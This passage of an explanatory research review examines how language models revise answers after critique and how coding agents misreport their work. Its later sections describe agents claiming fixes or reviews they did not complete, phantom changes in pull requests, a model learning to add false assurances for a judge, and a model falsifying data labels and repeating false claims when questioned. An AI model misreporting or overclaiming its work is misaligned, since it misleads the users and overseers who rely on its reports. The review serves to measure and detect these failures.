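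Even with informed critics, models left about 26% of the failed criteria unrepaired, which makes it hard to produce an answer that must satisfy every criterion. If a first attempt fails four criteria, as GPT-5.2's podcast review did, and each has an independent 73.8% chance of repair, the chance of repairing all four is about 30%. In the actual runs with informed critics, the share of tasks solved within five attempts ranged from 27% for Gemini 3 Flash to 50% for Claude Opus 4.7.

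### A checklist of everything that is still wrong

*RefineBench* seems to reach a much more optimistic conclusion. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields and include Korean university essay questions, California bar exam questions, university mathematics and statistics problems, and items from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Each problem has a checklist with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no questions about the answer. The researchers had language models draft most of the checklists from reference answers, then reviewed them by hand. Experts later judged 96.1% of a sample of 854 checklist items appropriate.

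Each of 34 models wrote an answer and could revise it up to four times. GPT-4.1 graded every version against a checklist, and a model passed a problem only if its answer met every item. In self-refinement, the model received no feedback and could stop if it found nothing left to improve. In guided refinement, it received the items its answer had failed, rewritten as instructions. For example, "Does the response accurately...?" became "The response should accurately...".

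The next table gives pass rates for five models. The last column, calculated from the published round-by-round scores, gives the share of all guided revisions that left at least one checklist item unmet. The calculation assumes that a model stops revising a problem once it has passed.

| Model | First answer | After four rounds, no feedback | After one guided revision | After four guided revisions | Guided revisions that left an item unmet |
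|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 91.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 79.0% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 30.1% | 91% |

Self-refinement barely helped the models, whose overall scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points over four rounds. Law was a partial exception, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Models typically stopped after three or four versions, long before their answers were complete. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% less reasoning after its first answer, and in one example its later reasoning mostly confirmed that the existing solution was correct.

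Guided refinement brought most large models close to a perfect score. As with Llama-3.1-70B, the main obstacle in self-refinement seems to have been finding the faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate was 31.3% without the checklist and 75.8% when it had the full checklist but wasn't told which items it had failed. In another test, researchers supplied only half of the checklist items as feedback. Models handled those items well and the rest poorly, so a critique that lists only some of the faults will probably leave the others unfixed.

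The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with people on 90% of a sample of individual items. If its mistakes were independent, it would grade a ten-item checklist without error only about a third of the time. The strict pass rate could so be too high or too low, and repeated grading gives a faulty answer several chances to pass by luck. GPT-5's relatively low guided score may be partly due to a token limit. The researchers capped reasoning models at 10,000 tokens, reasoning included, and acknowledge that a higher cap might change the results.

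### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Yen and colleagues found that 56% of revisions left something unresolved, while models in RefineBench approached perfect scores. The gap arises mostly because Yen and colleagues' 842 labels count revisions, whereas RefineBench's headline scores count problems. Easy problems are solved after one revision and hard ones return for the next round, so a count of revisions includes many repeated failures on the same hard problems. GPT-5, for example, ended with 79% of the RefineBench problems solved, but about two thirds of its individual revisions still left at least one item unmet (see the last column of the RefineBench table).

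Yen and colleagues also found near-perfect results with explicit feedback on tasks suited to it. On AdvancedIF, seven models solved between 40% and 67% of 30 tasks on the first attempt. All seven solved 93% to 100% within five attempts when they received a verdict on every grading criterion after each failure. The remaining difference comes partly from the critiques. RefineBench restates every failed item as an instruction, while some of the 842 revisions responded to probing questions or to lists of at most two failed tests.

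Models in RefineBench gained almost nothing without feedback, which appears to conflict with Yen and colleagues' study, where independent attempts repaired 36.5% of the failed criteria. Choosing the best attempt raises that figure, because an answer that happens to meet a criterion the first one missed counts as a repair even if the next answer misses it again. RefineBench instead scores the last version the model produced. Without feedback, models fully succeeded on only 0% to 13% of the document-reasoning tasks within five attempts.

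### Complete and correct feedback

Some of the failures above could be due to vague, incomplete or wrong critiques. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using tasks with requirements that a program can check exactly, such as writing a given number of words while keeping certain phrases, putting particular words in particular positions, or avoiding forbidden words. After each attempt, the program reported every remaining violation, and the same rules decided whether the model had succeeded. Nineteen models had up to eight revisions on each of 1,440 tasks.

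Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The newest commercial models in the study fixed almost every flagged problem, but many others failed often even though they had been told exactly what was wrong. Model size was a poor predictor of success. For example, Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B reached 56.0%.

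Better first drafts do not fully explain these gaps. When two models revised the same drafts on the word-count tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate 43 to 77 points higher than the model it was paired with. In another test, the researchers asked models for specific changes in length. For requests between cutting 10 words and adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's typical change was zero words. The researchers recorded only word counts in this test, so some of those revisions may have been unchanged and others cosmetic.

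In failed runs, the model often resubmitted an earlier draft, as Qwen3 Coder Flash did with its first program. Jiang and colleagues count any output identical to an earlier draft, which catches repeats that a comparison with only the last attempt would miss. Their tasks are narrow, though. Language models, which process text in tokens, are known to have difficulty counting words. A model that cannot hit a word count may still be able to correct a false statement.

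## Can a model rewrite its explanation and keep the wrong answer?

Yes, and this is easy to see in reasoning tasks. When a question has one correct answer, researchers can compare the model's answers across attempts without judging its explanations. If the model writes a new explanation but reaches the same wrong answer, the revision is a cosmetic edit.

In an example from *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-4-Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, had to name the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. It chose wheat, option B, and cited the work of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. A second model, which had the correct option but could not reveal it, wrote a critique asking Scout to find the crop that was the real catalyst. Scout's next answer added a sentence about disease-resistant wheat, borrowed the word "catalyst" to describe Borlaug's varieties,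 and chose option B again. The mistake is understandable, since the critique never explained why wheat was wrong and popular accounts of the Green Revolution often start with Borlaug's wheat.

A model can keep rewording its explanation over many revisions without changing its answer. In *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, Bentley DeVilling asked three small models to review and improve their own answers ten times. Without any outside check, the average edit distance between successive versions fell from 0.193 to 0.087, so even the late versions were still changing somewhat. Yet wrong answers to the checkable tasks often remained. This is one person's study of older models, but the result is plausible.

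### Ten rounds of critiques written from the answer key

DeVilling's models received no critique. *Feedback Friction* tests the opposite extreme, trying to rule out a poor critique, the usual explanation for a failed revision.

A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini writes a critique, with access to the correct answer and to a worked solution if the dataset has one. A filter masks the final answer wherever it appears in the critique, including the letter of the correct option. The solver receives the question, all its earlier attempts and the critique of each, and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Only wrong answers go back for revision, so a model's accuracy cannot fall.

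The nine tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams in many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and base 16. The solvers were Llama-3.3 70B, Llama-4 Scout, Llama-4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering.

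Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score of an ideal model that used all the feedback. The best models finished 15 to 25 points below that score on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model passed 20% accuracy in base 16.

Detailed critiques helped the Llama models more than a bare notice that the answer was wrong. With full critiques, Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than with the notice, and Scout gained 33.3 points.

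On multiple-choice questions, the solvers often stayed with one or two options over several rounds, although the researchers give no rate for this. This is strange because a solver told that its answer is wrong can rule that option out. On a four-option question, it would then reach the correct answer by the fourth attempt at the latest, without understanding the subject or the critique. Even a model that picked at random among the three options other than its last would leave only 2.6% of the questions it first got wrong unsolved after nine more attempts. Because guessing can correct most wrong answers, Maverick's final 96.5% on GPQA is less impressive than it sounds.

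### How much of the failure is resistance?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the exchanges and assign a cause to each failure to solve a problem. The label "resistance" means that the critique was sound but the solver did not use it.

| Task | Solver | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
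| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These are shares of the problems still unsolved after ten rounds, so they do not mean that Claude ignored 63% to 100% of the critiques it received. Very few problems may be left unsolved. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a shortfall of 15 to 25 points is about five to seven of them. The paper does not give the counts for GPQA, but 85.7% would match six out of seven.

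The labels also warrant some caution, although people agreed with o4-mini on 96% of the failures they checked. o4-mini's instructions define the relevant category as a failure to incorporate feedback properly, which includes cases where the solver understands the critique but cannot do the mathematics. The instructions also include a category for problems beyond the solver's ability, and it seems unlikely that none of the unsolved competition problems belonged there.

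The table also may not be independent evidence of the plateau. The paper refers to this classification to explain how it calculated the target accuracy, so it presumably counts a problem as within reach whenever o4-mini attributed the error to the solver. If so, the gap below the target and the shares in the table come from the same judgments.

The "poor feedback" column is at least 25% on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, where GPT-4.1 mini had only the final answer to work from, so having the correct answer does not guarantee a good critique. As one would expect, the figures are much lower on AIME and GPQA, where it had full solutions.

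Two features of the experiment also limit how far the results generalize. First, all the solvers date from early 2025 or before, and the newest commercial models corrected almost everything in the exact-feedback tests described earlier. Second, four of the five solvers ran at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. If it gives option B a 51% chance and option C 49%, it will answer B every time unless the critique shifts the odds. Claude with extended thinking ran at temperature 1 and also got stuck, so temperature 0 cannot fully explain why the solvers got stuck.

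### Four explanations that found little support

The researchers tested whether overconfidence makes models stubborn. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its first answer:

confidence = exp( (1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token) )

where *T* is the number of tokens. High confidence predicted a correct first answer but was a poor guide to how much the model improved with feedback.

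This measure may be too blunt to settle the question, because a long explanation hides almost all of the model's doubt about the answer itself. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, and the model gives each of the first 199 a probability of 0.99. If it also gives the last token, the option letter, a probability of 0.99, the measured confidence is 0.990. If it gives that letter only 0.50, the measured confidence is still 0.987.

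For Llama-3.3 on PopQA, one measure of familiarity, Wikipedia page views for the people and things in a question, had no consistent relation to accuracy. A second measure, how often the model got a question right in 100 tries, predicted final accuracy but had no consistent relation to the accuracy gains.

Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication, where it started at 0.9%, than on five-digit multiplication, where it started at 2.2%. If long chains of reasoning were the obstacle, it should have improved less on the six-digit problems.

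The last possibility was that every model fails certain questions. The researchers compared the failures of the three Llama models and found few in common. All three models failed two of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them failed, and five of 14 on AIME. The researchers conclude that failures are mostly particular to each model. That is fair, but the overlap on AIME is larger than chance would produce. The published counts imply 31 failures among the three models, or about ten each on 30 problems. If those failures were unrelated, all three models would have failed about one problem in common.

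The paper therefore does not establish a cause. None of the four tests varied who had written the earlier attempts or whether the solver could see them, but other studies have tested both.

### Forcing a different answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tried to keep Scout and Maverick from repeating the same answer. In one version, they raised the temperature by 0.15 each round, starting from 0. The outputs became more varied, but accuracy hardly changed.

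Next they kept the rising temperature, drew 25 answers per round and discarded any answer the model had already given. Those answers were known to be wrong, because only unsolved problems continue to the next round. They then picked at random from the remaining answers, or from all 25 if none remained. Accuracy improved on both multiple-choice and other tasks, but it still fell short of the target on every dataset.

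The remaining errors are more informative than the improvement. On a four-option question, three different wrong answers leave only the correct one. Such a question can stay unsolved for ten rounds only if, in most rounds, every one of the 25 samples repeats an option already ruled out or contains no readable answer. The remedy also does little to make the model use its critique, because a program rules out the wrong options.

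### Repeating an error more often than chance

A repeated wrong answer may just be the model's best guess, which it would have given without seeing a draft. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), models first answered questions immediately and then worked through them with full step-by-step reasoning, often reaching the same wrong answer.

Tran found that trivia errors were just as stable. Asking only the question in a fresh chat fixed none of the 81 persistent errors mentioned earlier, while supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%. A critique that can't reveal the answer may not help a model that doesn't know it, so some of the apparent resistance on TriviaQA could be due to missing knowledge.

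A fair test therefore has to compare how often a model repeats an error when it retries with how often it makes the same error from scratch. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with two small open models in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*. After a wrong answer, the model saw its last response and a notice that it had failed, with test output for code, and tried again. They also drew 24 independent answers to each problem and counted how many contained the same error. On MATH-500, two responses share an error if they give the same wrong final answer, even if their explanations differ. On the coding sets, LiveCodeBench and MBPP+, they share an error if they produce the same failed-test report.

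| Model | Task | Same error after feedback | Same error in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 60.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench | 41.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | MBPP+ | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 56.0% | 21.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | LiveCodeBench | 27.4% | 9.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | MBPP+ | 36.4% | 38.2% |

On mathematics, Qwen repeated its error almost four times as often as chance would predict. It ran at temperature 1, so deterministic output doesn't explain the repetition. Problems that stay wrong for many rounds count more heavily in these figures, but averaging within each problem first still gives 52.5%. Feedback helped, since Qwen repeated 73.4% of its mathematics errors when the prompt only asked it to review its answer. The excess over chance is smallest on MBPP+, where the model could see which test had failed.

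Larger, older models could also do worse than guessing. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, models were told only that their answer to a four-option question was incorrect. Random guessing among the other three options would be expected to correct 33.3% of errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, while Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only about 17%. The paper also tested GPT-5.2, but only without feedback, and reviewing its answers lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

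Model families can differ greatly in how often they correct a wrong answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that a GPT model kept its wrong answers to answerable questions in about 72% of cases after the user challenged them, while a DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its errors.

### The same mistake in new material

Unlike these tasks, which each have one correct answer, the task in *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) has many. Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, were asked to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

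A valid question had to be clear and fairly simple, with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy the existing test. Each of the 64 sessions called for four questions. In half of the sessions the models invented them, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions elsewhere. Three model judges checked every question, and one objection was enough to reject it. For each failure, the model wrote an explanation of what had gone wrong, some keywords and a set of instructions, and then tried again with each of these in turn. It also retried once without any of them.

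Of the 256 first attempts, 59 (23%) were valid. Revision raised the average to 44%, but 85.4% of the 567 failed retries failed in the same category as the first attempt.

The 85.4% figure is less bad than it sounds, partly because a few kinds of failure, such as variations on existing test questions, were so common that two unrelated failures would often match. When the researchers shuffled the failure labels among retries of the same type, 74.7% still matched, so the excess over chance is real but modest, at about 11 points. The figure also excludes retries that succeeded. If every failed question went through all four kinds of retry, about 61% of all retries repeated the original category of failure. The judges agreed only moderately with people (kappa 0.54).

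Weatherhead and colleagues argue that the improvement comes mostly from trying again. The results for invented questions support this, since about 13% of retries succeeded, compared with 17% of first attempts. But on the search task, retries succeeded more often than first attempts (about 44% compared with 29%), which doesn't fit their argument. Plain retries did about as well as retries with keywords or instructions. Retries with an explanation did best on average, but the advantage was not statistically significant for six of the eight models.

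One case from the search task closely resembles the wheat answer. The model o4-mini proposed a riddle about lily pads that spread exponentially, and wrote in its reasoning that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the test. The riddle is one of the test's standard questions. On the retry, o4-mini wrote a new justification and submitted the same riddle.

Extra reasoning did not help with this task. The paper reports a small disadvantage for reasoning models, but its per-model averages show the same gain, about 22 points, for reasoning and other models. Reasoning may help more with code. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over repeated rounds of execution feedback, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often levelled off after one or two. Those models had error reports from running the code, whereas the puzzle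 writers had only their own account of what had gone wrong.

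## How often do models report fixes they did not make?

Most of what researchers know about claimed fixes comes from software, because they can compare the code a coding agent changed with its written account of the change. In these comparisons, the share of false or misleading accounts ranges from under 2% to over a third, and much of that gap comes from differences in what each study counts.

### Pull requests and their descriptions

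A pull request starts from a *branch*, a separate copy of a project's code that a programmer or an agent has edited. GitHub, the best-known site for shared projects, shows the maintainers a title, a description and the *diff*, which lists line by line what the branch adds and removes. The maintainers can ask for changes, merge the branch or close the request.

A diff shows what changed but seldom why, and long diffs take time to read, so reviewers use the description of the change to decide which files to read closely and what to test. A reviewer who reads that a new test covers the missing condition may not check that the test exists.

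Some coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, automatically write the description when they open a pull request. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, followed 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar requests by people. Of the merged Claude Code requests, 54.9% went in without revision.

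### Comparing descriptions with code

Gong and colleagues studied 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents, all from projects with more than 100 stars (a GitHub user's bookmark). That is far too many to read by hand, so they scored how well each description matches the code:

similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope signal measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of changed code. The file-type signal checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, were changed. The task-type signal checks whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues labelled any pull request that scored below 0.61 as highly inconsistent.

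| Agent | Pull requests | Highly inconsistent | Merged, if highly inconsistent | Merged, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All five | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The overall rate of 1.7% corresponds to 406 inconsistent pull requests. This rate depends heavily on each agent's share of the pull requests, since Codex submitted 72% of all requests and Copilot submitted 58% of the inconsistent ones. The Claude Code figure is based on two pull requests.

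The score is a crude measure. If each signal runs from 0 to 1, a complete mismatch in file types lowers an otherwise perfect score to 0.6, just under the threshold. A complete mismatch in only scope or only task type lowers it to 0.7, which passes. None of the signals tests whether the code does what the agent claims. Suppose an agent writes that it added the missing `WHERE` condition to the database command, but the diff only reformats the file. The file type, wording and length could all match, and the false claim would then pass with a high score.

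To test the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Its precision was 0.742, which corresponds to 23 correct flags out of 31. Its recall was 0.548, which corresponds to catching 23 of the 42 requests that people judged misaligned.

The 19 missed cases affect the total more than the eight false alarms. The score passed 569 of the 600 labelled requests, and 19 of those (3.3%) were misaligned. At the same rate, it would have missed about 760 cases in the full dataset, and the true share of misaligned pull requests would be about 4.6%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the range of scores, which probably overrepresents doubtful cases. A second automatic method, which compared the description and code using an embedding model, did much worse. Such a model represents texts as lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers.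 The method flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were right.

### Phantom changes

The researchers also sorted 432 inconsistent pull requests by the kind of mismatch. In 45.4% of them, the description listed changes missing from the code (phantom changes). Descriptions left out significant changes in another 22.0% and contained boilerplate or unfinished text in 18.8%. Phantom changes were most common in inconsistent pull requests for tests (55%) and bug fixes (53.5%), and those in bug-fix requests most closely match claimed fixes.

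The paper gives no rate of phantom changes across all pull requests. The 45.4% doesn't measure this, and multiplying it by 1.7% to get 0.8% would be invalid because the two figures use different samples and definitions. The 1.7% is the share of requests that the score flagged, with a threshold set to catch only clear misalignment. The 432 requests behind the 45.4% include partly aligned ones and some that the score never flagged, and they exclude flagged requests whose descriptions turned out to be accurate.

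Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's annotated cases, but some of these may be unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that an agent sometimes opens a pull request before doing the work and then never finishes. If such a request described planned changes and contained no code, it would presumably count as a phantom change, although few reviewers would mistake it for a completed fix. Maintainers merged only eight of Copilot's 234 highly inconsistent requests, which fits this explanation. But the paper does not report how many requests were empty or placeholders, so Copilot's 8.7% is a poor measure of how often it misreports finished work.

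Copilot also accounts for much of the 52-point difference in acceptance. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%, a gap of 20 points. A gap remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but this is only an association. An agent that does a job badly may write both poor code and a poor description, and a maintainer who rejects the code may never have compared it with the description.

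### Checking each claim against the agent's log

A pull request shows the finished code but not everything the agent did to produce it. Session logs record the agent's commands, the output and the conversation with the developer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 such sessions and has a category for inaccurate self-reporting. In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked end to end. The developer's next message was an error about a missing database column.

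Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared the claims in 435 reports, each from a separate session, with that session's log. They call a claim unfaithful if it conflicts with the log or goes beyond what the log establishes. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

This is about 22 times the rate in Gong and colleagues' study, but the two studies' standards were very different. A report in this sample has about six claims that the researchers could settle, and a single unfaithful claim is enough to count the whole report as unfaithful. The published accuracy figures for their detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. If these claims were spread randomly, roughly three quarters of the reports would contain at least one, so they must be concentrated in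 a minority of reports. Some of the unfaithful claims are minor, such as a wrong count of files, and others are unsupported but not known to be false.

The sample is limited to public projects whose developers chose to publish their logs. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels. Yang and colleagues present the 37% as a description of these reports, not as an estimate for all agents' work.

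They analysed 339 other claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 3.8% misstated whether an action had happened or what it had changed. Among the false claims that users noticed, then, agents seldom invented work and usually reported a result that their real work had not produced.

In one case, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. The errors continued, because every SQL statement began with a comment and the routine that received them discarded them all. In another case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 at a time.

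A third agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong branch, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

Comparing the description with the diff would not catch the first two, because the edits exist. Someone has to run the code or trace what happens to the data. Once challenged, the median false report took three more user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time to sort out.

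Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker that compares claims with the log using guidance drawn from these patterns. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. When the researchers simply asked the same underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were right. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the patterns.

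False reports also occur in review tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents never opened at least one required file in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of incomplete runs were misleading, either because the agent claimed a complete review or because it did not mention the gap. These percentages include silence as well as false statements, so they are not rates of false claims. Silence and false claims carry the same practical danger, however, and runs with an overclaim missed more of the planted defects than runs in which the agent opened every file.

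### Developers' tests of their own models

AI companies also test models for false reports before release and publish the results in *system cards*, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts false reports as "deception", which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition does not require intent.

The coding test in that card gives an agent a task with an obstacle it cannot remove, such as missing network access or a job far too large to finish. The agent should report the obstacle. OpenAI's o3 responded deceptively in 47% of cases, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so in 17%. Because the tasks were impossible, these rates measure how models report failure, not how often they misreport ordinary work. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on similar tasks, rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish,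 so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over the written reasoning of o3 and GPT-5 in conversations representative of real traffic. It flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. Both models are more than a year old, so these rates are best treated as historical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports newer results from a coding test whose tasks were chosen to provoke misleading final reports, including false reports of completed actions or checks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly eight times that of GPT-6 Sol. These ratios do not show how common the problem is, since a fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10% or 0.4% against 0.1%.

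OpenAI ran all the tests in the table below on its own models. The two 2026 tests with percentages measure something broader than false reports of completed coding work.

| Test | What OpenAI counted | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks, August 2025 | Deceptive responses | o3: 47% | GPT-5: 17% |
| Conversations like real traffic, August 2025 | Responses flagged for any deception | o3: 4.8% | GPT-5: 2.1% |
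| Coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, September 2026 | Misleading final reports | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4 times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |
| Search tool switched off, September 2026 | Final messages that did not mention it | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% |
| Replayed internal coding tasks, September 2026 | Tasks with a lower-severity flag of any kind | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.46% | GPT-6 Astra: 13.62% |

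GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, failed to mention the missing search tool in more than three quarters of cases. The size of the improvement depends on the version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra differed by a factor of ten in the original version and by a factor of almost 50 in the updated one, which produced the percentages above.

The replayed tasks are the closest to everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions and had each model produce a new final turn. It calls overclaimed success a typical example of lower-severity misbehaviour, but the flags also cover other faults, such as ignored restrictions. The flags depend partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of the drop from 19.46% for Sol to 13.62% for Astra could therefore come from weaker detection.

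### Error or deception?

These rates don't show why a model made a false report. The model may not have known that its edit failed, or it may have written its summary from the plan instead of the result. Training may have rewarded reports that sound complete. The model may also have had the correct information and reported something else.

The best-documented explanation is silent failure. In the missing-tables case, the routine discarded the SQL without producing an error, and the agent took its edit as proof that the tables would exist. In 56 (16.5%) of the 339 challenged claims that Yang and colleagues analysed, the agent similarly treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that a feature worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real system, where it started in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next try.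 These reports were careless, but they can be explained without an intention to mislead.

The evidence that models write summaries from their plans is more circumstantial. One agent reported adding a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the component that displays the tooltip. The agent may have copied the list from its plan, but this could also be an ordinary oversight.

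*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, has a similar example. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but it had never run the final version. The report may have been true of an earlier version. A direct test would change the result of an edit after the agent had made its plan, then check whether the agent's report matches the plan or the file.

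Training rewards could make all of this worse. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 card, a model can learn to trick a fallible grader because success earns a high reward. The fall from 47% to 17% after OpenAI rewarded honest admissions is consistent with this, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Yang and colleagues describe a related case in Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from a model judge rose, but its accuracy did not. Whether a similar reward explains coding agents' reports is untested.

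Yang and colleagues also propose an experiment in which a judge scores three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. If the overstated report scored highest, training on that judge's scores would reward false claims.

In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claimed the work was complete, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes understate what was done, so this pattern suggests a bias towards reporting success. It does not show the cause, because a summary written from a plan, a badly designed reward and a deliberate falsehood would all produce errors in this direction.

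Evidence that models knowingly misstate what they did is rarer, and it depends on how deception is defined. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes an impossible coding task. When Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and deception, adopted a stricter definition of deception, the rate of covert actions on that task fell from 57% to 2.1%.

A later Apollo test, described in OpenAI's Astra card, comes closer to showing that a model had a choice. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When Apollo added to the prompt that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 runs expected at the earlier rate. Honest labelling mistakes should not depend so strongly on the stakes, although the longer prompt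 may also have made the task clearer. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

That scenario has little in common with a bug fix, though. The possibility of a test also appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the low rates.

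When an agent falsely reports a fix, researchers first need to establish whether it had seen evidence of the failure before it wrote the report. If it had not, the report may be careless but isn't a lie. If it had, researchers could test for deception by keeping the log the same and changing only what would matter to a deceiver, such as whether the reader can check the work or what depends on the answer. An innocent error should occur about equally often in each version. A neutral question such as "Did the migration run?" would also help, since an agent that overlooked a line in the log might find it on a second reading.

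The model's written reasoning can be strong evidence when it records a failure and the model then reports success. Reasoning that doesn't mention a failure proves much less, particularly for Astra, which OpenAI found could control its written reasoning better than earlier models could.

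## Does a model hold on to a draft because it wrote it?

People often defend their own writing, and a model that returns a draft without fixing its faults can seem to be doing the same. The *authorship hypothesis* is that a model changes a text less readily if it wrote the text itself. If so, a user could get better revisions by giving the draft to a second model or presenting it as someone else's. Otherwise, these steps are extra work with no benefit.

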